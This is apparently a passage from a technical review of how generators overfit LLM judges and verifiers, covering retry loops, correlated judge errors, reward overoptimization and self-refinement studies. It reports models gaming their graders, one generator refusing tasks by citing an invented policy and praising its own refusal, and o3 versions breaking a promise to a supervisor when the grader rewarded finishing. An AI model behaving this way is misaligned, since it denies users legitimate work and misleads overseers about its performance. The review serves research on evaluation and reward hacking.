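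Their *Frontier Ladder* combines such a margin with noise, in the manner of the Shaky Ladder. It keeps a list of profiles and handles each new candidate as follows:

1. It finds the weighting under which the candidate improves most on the profiles in the list.
2. It adds noise and compares this improvement with a threshold.
3. If the improvement falls short, the list stays as it is.
4. If the improvement is large enough, it adds the candidate's profile to the list, with noise on every criterion.
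5. It then reports the best value in the list under the weighting that the user has requested.

The first step has to consider every permitted weighting, because otherwise the mechanism might discard a candidate that is poor under the current user's weighting but best under a later user's. Frontier capacity limits how many profiles can enter the list, just as 1/η limits the number of releases in the original Ladder.

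The guarantee is useful only for very few criteria. For a tolerance of ten points, the analysis uses a margin of a quarter of a point, which gives a general capacity bound of 401 to the power d for d criteria. The bound is about 161,000 for two criteria and 64 million for three, which is more than almost any search would submit. Beyond that point, the proof offers no advantage over adding noise to every score. If users may look at only one criterion at a time, the capacity for five criteria is only 2,001. Developers therefore gain far more by settling on a few permitted comparisons in advance than by relying on the mechanism to handle them all.

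### What this means for rubrics

Judges that apply a rubric usually give feedback on several criteria. *Outcomes*, the tutorial with the brief on electric-car charging, used seven topic criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares judges that read one criterion at a time with judges that read the whole rubric at once. Both return a separate verdict for each criterion. Those verdicts, averaged over a test sample, form the kind of profile that Allouah and Duchi study.

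A developer who sees seven pass rates after every round can't rely on the Ladder's protection just by adopting only clear improvements, because that rule does not specify which improvements count. The developer might keep every version that does better on at least one criterion and no worse on the others, or decide halfway through that citations matter more than coverage. Either choice makes it easier to mistake chance differences for progress. For T = 1,000 rounds, the natural logarithm of T is about seven, the same as the number of criteria. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so this does not prove that a seven-part rubric is in the worst case, but the attacks succeeded on benchmarks with five to ten criteria.

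The safest course is to combine the criteria into one total, using weights fixed before the search begins, and report only that total through a Ladder. The separate scores can still guide the generator if they come from training tasks. If the developer needs several scores from the test sample, each criterion can have its own Ladder, and the number of releases grows only in proportion to the number of criteria. This no longer holds if the developer switches to the total because it looks better, or to a new combination of criteria.

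A long rubric may be less dangerous than it looks if its scores tend to rise and fall together, because the more they do, the more it behaves like a single score. One cause of such agreement is the *halo effect*, in which a rater's general impression influences every separate mark. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how far marks for different traits of an essay moved together after allowing for the quality of the essay. On two sets of essays, the median figures for LLM judges were 0.19 and 0.37. The two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. These values depend heavily on the method of calculation, but they give no reason to expect an LLM judge's scores on different criteria to behave like a single score.

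Developers can also mix the criteria deliberately. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains language models on rubric scores and leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step, to stop the model from learning what a particular judge will accept. Leaving out 30–50% of the criteria worked best. In Allouah and Duchi's terms, this changes the weighting in every round, so on a small, reused set of test cases it could expose more chance differences than a fixed total would. A developer may have to accept some more sampling error to make the judge harder for the generator to exploit.

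## Judge errors that a larger test sample does not remove

Thresholdout, the Ladder and the counting bounds limit only sampling error. Even if a developer tested every candidate on unlimited cases, the search would still drift toward outputs the judge overrates.

Suppose the candidates' target quality has a standard deviation of ten points, and the judge's error, which is unrelated to quality, has a standard deviation of five. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²), or 11.2 points, so the highest-scoring of 100 candidates scores about 28 points above average. Quality accounts for 100/125, or 80%, of the variance in scores, and if both quality and error are normally distributed, the same share of the winner's lead is real. The winner is therefore about 22 points better than average and overrated by nearly six, regardless of the number of test cases.

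*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this rule and points out that under it quality always rises with the score, though more slowly. Quality can fall while the score rises only if the errors are of another kind, such as errors that grow as the generator moves away from ordinary outputs.

### Retrying until the judge accepts

The simplest way to exploit a judge is to keep trying. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, independently each time, and a generator that cannot solve the task submits 20 answers. The judge rejects all of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so it accepts one of them with probability 64%. In general, if the judge accepts a share *a* of bad answers, the chance of acceptance within T tries is

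1 − (1 − a)^T

*Bounded Loops* (2026) applies this formula to AI agents that resubmit their work to an automatic check until it passes. Reliability figures for such agents are usually based on a single try per task, so they leave out the effect of retries.

The 64% figure assumes independence. The table shows what happens if the judge still accepts 5% of bad answers on the first try, but in a different pattern.

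| When the judge accepts a bad answer | Chance of acceptance within 20 tries |
|---|---|
| 5% of the time on every task | 64% |
| 10% of the time on half the tasks, never on the others | 44% |
| 50% of the time on a tenth of the tasks, never on the others | 10% |
| Always on a twentieth of the tasks, never on the others | 5% |
| 5% of the time on the first try, one point more after each rejection | 96% |

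In the second, third and fourth rows, the judge's errors are correlated because they depend on the task. If the judge cannot detect a fault, it accepts the first answer that has it, and if it can, it keeps rejecting such answers, so further tries add little. Any such variation between tasks lowers the figure as long as the average error rate stays at 5%.

In the last row, the generator learns from the replies, and a gain of one percentage point per rejection is enough to make acceptance almost certain. *Bounded Loops* warns that its formula is too optimistic in this case. Statistical guarantees that assume a fixed ceiling on the error rate also fail, because a loop that learns to satisfy its check can exceed the ceiling.

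A developer also needs to know what share of accepted answers are wrong. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that if the generator retries until the judge accepts, this share equals the chance that a single try is wrong and passes, divided by the chance that a single try passes. If a judge accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, about 5% of accepted answers are wrong when the generator is right half the time, 49% when it is right 5% of the time, and 83% when it is right 1% of the time. The formula doesn't include the number of tries, so retrying gets more answers accepted without making the accepted ones more reliable. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) drew the same conclusion about code, where imperfect tests limit accuracy no matter how many times the model resamples.

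*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) reports measurements of such a loop. Two small models attempted 72 tasks and tried again whenever a set of public checks rejected their first answer. Stricter final tests, run only after all the answers were in, failed 25 of the 69 accepted answers from one model and 11 of the 62 from the other. For the first model, 17 of 54 accepted first answers were wrong, compared with 8 of 15 accepted retries. The formula predicts this difference because the model retries only the tasks it finds hard. The second model showed no such difference (9 of 49 and 2 of 13), but these numbers are small.

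Error rates far above 5% are common among LLM judges. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), cites one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compared two ways of checking whether an agent had completed a task on a website. An LLM that judged each outcome accepted 31.7% of the failures. Programs that an LLM had written beforehand to check the outcomes accepted only 3.5% of the failures, but also only 77.8% of the successes, compared with 98.6% for the LLM judge. If errors were independent across tries, an agent that always fails would have a 90% chance of passing the LLM judge at least once in six tries, and about a 50% chance of passing the programs at least once in 20.

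### Judges as a sample

Holdout theory can bound overfitting to test cases because the developer draws the cases from a larger population. The developer could also draw k judges at random from a large population of possible judges, made up of different models, prompts and rubrics, and average their scores. For a candidate fixed in advance, each judge's score is then an independent draw whose expected value is the population average, so Hoeffding's inequality and the bounds built on it apply with k as the sample size.

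The numbers are discouraging. For a margin of ten points with 95% confidence, a developer would need 185 judges, and ten judges give a margin of 43 points. If the generator gets feedback from the panel, every bit requires about 35 more judges, so 20 pass-or-fail replies would take almost 880. (These are worst-case figures. Judges that usually give similar scores have a smaller spread, and fewer of them would do.)

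The bound only limits how far the panel's score can be from the average score of all such judges, and those judges may all overrate the same outputs. If every judge prefers long answers, a larger panel measures that preference more precisely but does not remove it. Judges made by giving one model different prompts are the easiest to create, but they still share that model's blind spots.

The correlation between judges' errors shows how large the shared part is. If k judges have equally variable errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the error of their average has the same variance as the average of

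k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As k grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ and goes no higher.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would be expected to agree on a wrong label for fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent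 errors. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones because their errors were correlated, with a correlation of 0.21. The panel consisted of five small open-weight models, each used with two prompt styles. On the main dataset, errors were just as correlated between judges with different prompt styles as between judges with the same style.

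Errors were more correlated among better models. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies, each 91–93% accurate, and found a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, making the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer.

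Combining strong and weak judges made the panel's errors more independent. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small models, and a panel of six leading and five small models was worth 3.8 independent judges. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of the three strongest models alone (93.3%). Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number of judges, 3.8 in this case, describes the variance of the judges' average and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

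For the generator that retries 20 times, a second judge would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first judge's. If each judge accepts 5% of bad answers and the developer requires both to accept, a bad answer passes 0.25% of the time, and the chance that one passes within 20 tries drops from 64% to 5%. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.56, both accept 2.9% of bad answers, and the chance drops only to 45%.

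A majority vote can even be wrong more often than a single judge. If each judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of nine accepts it 73% of the time, even if their verdicts on each answer are otherwise independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports this effect for LLM judges with shared blind spots and warns against assuming that majority votes converge on the truth.

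### The rise and fall of true reward

The best-known measurements of an overfitted judge come from work on *reward models*. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, then use its scores to improve a language model. Measuring how this affects true quality would take a great many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large reward model of six billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of outputs to train smaller "proxy" models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

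They tried two methods. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In *reinforcement learning*, training makes answers that score well more likely. For both, they measured how far the generator had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is the square root of this divergence and R the gain in gold score, the results fit

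best-of-n: R = d(A − Bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(A − B ln d)

where A and B are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. The proxy's score keeps rising with d, but the gold score rises, peaks and falls. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = A/(2B), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues found this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for 60,000.

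Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. A KL penalty, which discourages the generator from moving far from its starting point, did not raise the gold score at any given distance from that point and acted much like stopping training early. Larger generators gained less from optimization but overfitted the proxy by about the same amount.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, and any given answer is relevant to a share p of prompts. They prove that no method can gain more than

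σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence. The first term has the same square-root form as Russo and Zou's bound on selection bias. The second sets a ceiling that further optimization cannot raise. With 100,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the limits meet at a divergence of 7.6, and ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by only 14%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

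Part of a reward model's judge error is itself sampling error, because developers train the model on a finite set of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons reduces this part of the error, but running the trained reward model on more test cases does not.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Many current LLM judges write out their reasoning before giving a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes judges safer to train against. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, was the gold judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of smaller judges on its scores. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score directly. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. Each judge then supplied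 the rewards for up to 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning on three small language models.

Every non-reasoning judge gave the generator scores that climbed toward the maximum, while the gold judge's scores eventually fell, a pattern called *reward hacking*. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Neither a KL penalty nor a rubric written by the gold judge prevented this.

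Ordinary accuracy tests would not have shown which judges were vulnerable. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8, or 89.7 with a rubric. The reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored 85.9. Yet the gold judge's scores for generators trained with the reasoning judges kept rising and ended very high.

Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that one of these generators had stopped doing the tasks. When asked for an essay on good habits, for example, it refused, cited an invented policy against writing essays, and added a note praising the refusal. All 100 answers they inspected followed this pattern. The gold judge gave such answers high marks even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn against them.

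GPT-4.1, a different judge using a different scoring format, was also taken in. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, it preferred this generator, a model with 8 billion parameters, to the baseline 89.6% of the time, which placed it above several much stronger models. (Generators trained from the other two base models did not do as well there.)

The gold judge had never scored this generator during training, but the smaller judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning and apparently picked up its blind spots too. Reasoning judges trained without the gold judge's reasoning led to the usual reward hacking, in which the gold score fell. The most serious danger of correlated judges is that a generator that overfits one judge can also get undeserved high scores from others it was never trained against.

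### When verifier errors take over

Developers often train models on tasks with an automatic *verifier*, a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when training against an imperfect verifier reduces correctness. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If it accepts a share p of all answers, and a share q of the accepted answers are wrong, the model is correct p(1 − q) of the time. For example, if p rises from 60% to 80% and q rises from 20% to 45%, the reward rises by 20 percentage points but correctness falls from 48% to 44%.

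The share of wrong answers can grow in two ways. First, wrong answers that pass the judge contribute to training in proportion to their number, so training reinforces them more as they become more common. Second, a change that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones may favour accepted wrong answers even more, for example when they end in the same digits as correct answers and are easier to produce. This second effect can also work in reverse and limit the share of wrong answers.

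In a simplified simulation, whether correctness improved depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. Correctness improved steadily when 10% were wrong, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the beginning at 50%.

Moya and colleagues also prove that developers cannot detect the problem from the training record, even if it contains every answer, reward and model parameter. The verifier gives the same reward to a correct answer and a wrong answer that passes, so the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. For the same reason, no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

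Checking answers independently of the verifier can reveal errors that the verifier misses. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits of each answer. Every prompt contained a hint in which the last two digits were right but the earlier ones were wrong. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

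They then added audits, which show whether an accepted answer is correct, and adjusted each training step to make the audited errors less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The planted hint made the error unusually easy to learn and perhaps also to correct.

### Which errors do the most damage

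The size of a verifier's error is a poor predictor of the harm it does. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true score can be computed exactly. The model must explain why a set of security rules allowed or blocked an action, citing the features of the situation that settled the decision. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can find every minimal set of features that is enough to settle each decision.

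Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven weakened versions of this exact verifier. They trained a four-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps and also scored every answer with the exact verifier. The model's true score was 0.731 before training.

| Verifier used for training | Its own score at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
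| Works from rules with one missing | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM identifies the cited features | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| Confuses related features | 0.961, 0.975 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% at random | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% at random | 0.456 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the final decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Checks only that the true reasons appear | 1.000 | 0.692 |
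| Checks only that the cited features are enough | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |

(Two figures mean two runs. The verifier's own score comes from training situations and the true score from 96 held-out ones, so they differ slightly even for the exact verifier.)

The last two verifiers had no penalty for irrelevant features, so the model learned to cite nearly every feature. In one explanation it listed eight when three determined the decision. The verifier that checked only the final decision gave almost every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

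By contrast, the verifier with a missing rule scored explanations much too low but usually ranked them in the right order, and the model trained against it did as well as the exact controls. The final reward alone would have misled a developer here, because the LLM judge and the three verifiers at the bottom of the table all gave scores close to 1.

A better predictor was how often the verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, which Arunkumar and colleagues could measure before training. The rate was 50% for the verifier that checked only the decision, 21% for the one that checked whether the cited features were enough, and 3% for one that confused related features. At the same rate of such errors, verifiers that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too strictly.

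The verifier that checked only whether the features were enough did damage in all ten further runs with other software and models, and the damage was statistically clear in seven. It was smaller, at 0.02 to 0.10 points compared with 0.22 earlier, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not find out why. The LLM judge's good result comes from a single run. That judge preferred the worse explanation only 9% of the time and tended to score too strictly, so the result shows what a carefully checked judge can do on one narrow task.

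### Models that follow the grader

Nothing so far has required the generator to represent the judge, because training reinforced whatever scored well. A capable generator may also build a representation of the judge and use it to choose its outputs. This is hard to observe, because a generator that aims at the judge's approval behaves the same as one that aims at what its developers intend, as long as the judge rewards the intended behaviour.

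Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader by changing those beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on separate sets of invented documents, thousands in all. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and the company's leaders preferred the opposite. In the other, the preferences were swapped. If each copy then wrote code in the style its supposed grader preferred, the model's beliefs about the grader were affecting its behaviour. When models had been trained to please a known authority, the method usually identified that authority.

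Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader over users, company leaders or the law. Choices changed much less across versions when a conflict did not involve the grader. The trend was strong on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

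Another experiment tested honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leaders wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when they said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

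Training that explicitly rewarded cheating had a similar effect. It raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred code style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, the open model that Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge.

The o3 results come from versions without safety training, mostly on coding tasks, so they do not show how the released o3 behaves. The experiments still suggest that a new judge gives limited protection. Changing the judge may remove the advantage of a generator that has only learned one judge's weaknesses, but a generator that tries to work out what any grader rewards could start looking for the new judge's weaknesses at once.

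### What a better judge improves

These problems will fade as judges improve where developers can build an exact verifier. In Arunkumar and colleagues' control runs, training against the exact score left no judge error to exploit and raised the true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871.

Improvements short of that still help. If the judge in the retry example accepted 0.5% of bad answers instead of 5%, the chance of it accepting one within 20 tries would fall from 64% to under 10%. The chance would reach 64% after about 205 tries, so a judge with a tenth of the error rate allows about ten times as many tries at the same risk. In the experiments with reward models and non-reasoning judges, better judges likewise allowed more optimization before quality fell, and quality peaked at a higher level.

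Changing the format of the judgment can help as much as changing the model. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.47, which many developers would consider acceptable. But much of this agreement came from recognizing which prompts tended to get good answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and two-thirds of the pairs had tied scores. Picking the top-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice.

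When the judge compared two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% of pairs, and the share of the possible improvement that it captured rose from 21% to 61%. About 7% of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier. Landesberg also tested only a single choice by a fixed judge, with no generator adapting to it. Liu and colleagues trained generators against judges that compared pairs of answers. Training against the non-reasoning judge still led to reward hacking, and training against the reasoning judge produced a generator that praised its own answers and invented requirements that those answers met.

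Some of the remaining problems get worse as models become more capable. The most accurate judges in Hossain and colleagues' tests had the most strongly correlated errors, so adding another leading model as a second judge helps less than its accuracy suggests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that wrong answers from stronger generators pass a fixed check more often. A judge's error rate therefore depends on the generator as well. A developer who measures a 5% error rate before a search can't assume that it still holds afterwards, and has to check a fresh set of accepted answers by some means other than the judge.

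## What happens over rounds when an LLM judge gives the feedback

Only a few studies of models that revise their work on a judge's comments have also measured the results independently of the judge, with human ratings or a program that checks answers exactly. Most of these studies examine a simpler loop than the theory does. The judge comments on a single output and the generator revises it, with no averaging over test cases. The main dangers in this simpler loop are that the judge is wrong about the output or that the revision makes it worse.

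### Self-refinement and the early doubts

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known loop of this kind. A single language model produces an output, gives specific criticism of it, and revises it based on that criticism, with a separate prompt for each step. The loop ends when the model finds nothing more to fix, or after four rounds.

On seven tasks, the final versions scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than the first drafts, and most of the gain came early. On one task, writing a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and then 49.7 over three rounds. Mathematics scores hardly improved, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the solutions was that everything looked good.

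Some of the gains are hard to interpret because GPT-4 often stood in for human raters. Its preferences correlated with human ones at 68–82%, depending on the task. When GPT-4 also wrote and critiqued the text, it may simply have preferred versions that followed its own advice.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that some earlier successes with self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with that help, but without it fell to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, because the wrong options often looked relevant and asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards another one.

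Huang and colleagues also found that much of the apparent benefit of refinement on the sentence-writing task came from the feedback prompt, which described the task more fully than the starting prompt did. When they put the full description in the starting prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and refining them lowered the score to 75.1%.

These models and the exact figures are long out of date, but the two objections apply to any such loop. A judge that cannot recognise a right answer will lead the generator to abandon it, and a gain after feedback may be unrelated to the judge's verdicts.

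### Essays marked inside and outside the dialogue

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge in such a loop with human raters. The experiment started with 23 personal essays from students' college applications. An LLM judge marked each essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements, an LLM author rewrote it, and the two repeated this for five rounds. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both roles.

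Pan and colleagues also varied how much of the dialogue each role could see. The author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which made four settings and 92 series of drafts for each model.

Three human raters marked each draft with the same rubric, without seeing the dialogue. They came from a pool of 23 hired raters with backgrounds in the humanities, none of whom marked two drafts from the same series. A second copy of the LLM judge, with the same model and rubric, also marked every draft by itself. It had no access to the dialogue, and the author never saw its marks.

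With GPT-3.5, the judge in the dialogue and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks. Over the rounds, the judge's marks climbed well above the human marks, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. The marks from the copy of the judge outside the dialogue stayed close to the human marks. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where the human raters, like the judge, saw steady improvement. GPT-4 also inflated its marks, but by less, and the human marks for its essays rose in the later rounds.

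In one published series of rounds, the judge asked for deeper reflection, and the author added two sentences of general remarks about leadership at the end. The mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round the author returned the same text, and the mark for depth fell from 9 to 8 and the mark for detail from 9 to 7. A change of a point or two in a single mark therefore means little.

Reuse of a test sample cannot explain the gap between the judge and the humans, because both marked the same drafts. Lucky marks in earlier rounds can't explain it either, because the judge marked every new draft afresh. And if the essays had exploited a fixed weakness in how GPT-3.5 reads, the copy outside the dialogue would have overrated them too. Apart from chance, the dialogue was the only difference between the two judges, so it must have made the judge inside it more generous.

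The four settings support this explanation. The gap was clear when both roles saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant, even though one role saw more than it did when both saw one round.

Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared context leads author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way, but they did not test this directly. The study did not find the gap when the judge saw more of the dialogue than the author, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the judge rewards an author for taking its advice. But with only 23 essays, the study could easily have missed a smaller gap in the mixed settings.

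A developer can easily remove this error by having a fresh copy of the judge grade each draft, as happened with the electric-car brief, but a fresh copy still has all the weaknesses of the underlying model.

### A judge that lacks the instructions

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports larger experiments, from 2026, with exact scoring. The main one used 1,080 responses to instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Two small open models had written the responses, and each revised its own. The researchers compared five kinds of feedback:

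- An uninformed judge saw the response but not the instruction.
- An informed judge saw both and described the faults in free text.
- A restricted judge also saw both but could only name the types of requirement that the response had failed.
- An exact checker listed the requirements that the response had really failed.
- A control gave no report and only told the model to revise.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge. The program scored all the revisions, because a second LLM judge might have shared the first one's errors and counted them as improvements.

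On a subset of 300 responses, the researchers ran the loop for three rounds. With the uninformed judge, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, 70.6% and then 68.3%. With the informed judge, the share rose by 4.8, 2.5 and 0.2 points over the three rounds, to about 92.6%. The control ended at 89.9% and the exact checker at 93.1%.

Of the 16.8 points lost under the uninformed judge, 12 were lost in the first round. Most of the damage came from acting on a bad report once, though later rounds made it worse.

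Across the full set of responses, the uninformed judge's reports led the models in one round to fix 90 failed requirements and break 331 that they had already met. The control fixed 98 and broke 56, so the reports did not help the models find real faults. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and the models broke the other 146 while changing something else.

Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge. In a more realistic test, the judge saw the user's request without the checkable requirements, as if those were in a system prompt it could not read. Three one-round runs lost 8.0, 8.0 and 8.4 points. When the judge saw none of the task, telling the models to act on only its most serious complaint reduced the loss from 10.1 points to 3.8.

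The researchers repeated the one-round experiment on factual questions and school mathematics, with 300 of each:

| Feedback | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

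For the factual questions, the uninformed judge saw the question and lacked only the source material, which is common in practice, and it did no worse than the control. In mathematics, the bare request to revise did by far the most damage, making 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. The researchers' untested explanation is that a model can reread an instruction and find a requirement it missed, but finds nothing new to consult in a finished calculation, so it takes the request as a hint that its answer is wrong.

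Gemini was not a reliable critic even when it saw the task. On the mathematics problems, its informed reports led to 23 repairs and 29 new errors. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, informed feedback raised the three results by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points, while uninformed feedback still lowered all of them. Uninformed feedback was therefore harmful with both judges, but the benefit of informed feedback depended on the judge.

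### The accuracy of a reply and its length

The same study compared replies of very different lengths, which makes it a useful check on how far counting bits can go. All the judges in this comparison saw the instruction. The results are for one round on the 300 responses:

| Reply | Change in requirements met | Share of met requirements that the reply called failed |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | +3.6 points | – |
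| Types of requirement, named by the judge | +1.3 | 60.5% |
| Free-text criticism | +5.9 | 51.9% |
| Failed requirements, listed by the exact checker | +7.4 | 1.2% |
| Only told to revise | +5.9 | – |

Each score from 1 to 5 carried about 1.56 bits, out of a possible 2.32, because nearly two-thirds of the responses got a 5. The exact checker's list of failed requirements took about 1.5 bits to record, since responses in the full set had 1.5 requirements on average. Yet the list produced twice the gain of the score. Free text can carry thousands of bits, but it did no better than having no report.

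The ranking fits the accuracy of the reports much better. The exact checker was almost never wrong and produced the largest gain, while the judge's list of requirement types was wrong most often and produced the smallest. But the exact checker's advantage over free text is small enough to be chance.

None of this refutes the description-length bound. The bound limits how far a score on a reused sample can exceed the score on new cases, whereas this experiment measured whether the revised responses were better. A short reply from the judge can still make the responses worse, and a long one doesn't necessarily inflate the score on the reused sample. To test the bound, researchers would have to vary the length of the replies while keeping their accuracy the same, and compare scores on the reused cases with scores on new ones.

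The experiment does suggest that short replies can do harm, although a loose reading of the theory might imply that they are safe. Responses revised after a 1-to-5 score ended up 2.3 points worse than with no report. The models could tell from the score that something was wrong but not what, so they had to guess. Developers who shorten a judge's replies to protect a test sample may therefore get worse revisions.

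The accuracy explanation also has weaknesses. The researchers first predicted a different ranking of the feedback types and noticed this pattern only after that prediction failed. They then correctly predicted the pattern for the questions and the mathematics, but each test ranked only three kinds of feedback, so a random order would be right one time in six.

The researchers are unusually candid about their failed predictions. They wrote down 83 predictions before the experiments and tested 81. Only 32 met the standard they had set, and 50 went in the expected direction. Of the 21 about feedback loops, ten met the standard, including the prediction that an uninformed judge would make the responses worse in every round. Most of the quantitative predictions drawn from cybernetics, the theory behind the study, failed. The predictions have no public timestamp, so outsiders cannot verify when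 the researchers made them.

### When revising does the damage

If repeated revision can lower quality even without a judge's feedback, a fall in quality is weak evidence against the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* separates the effect of revision from the effect of the feedback. A model converted pictures of tables into web-page code, and the same model, acting as judge, returned a score from 0 to 100 and a list of errors. After seven revisions, a program scored each version from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct table.

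On 476 tables from company reports, average accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772, with nearly half of the loss coming in the first revision. On 272 tables from more varied documents, the average barely changed, even though a quarter of the tables got worse and a fifth got better.

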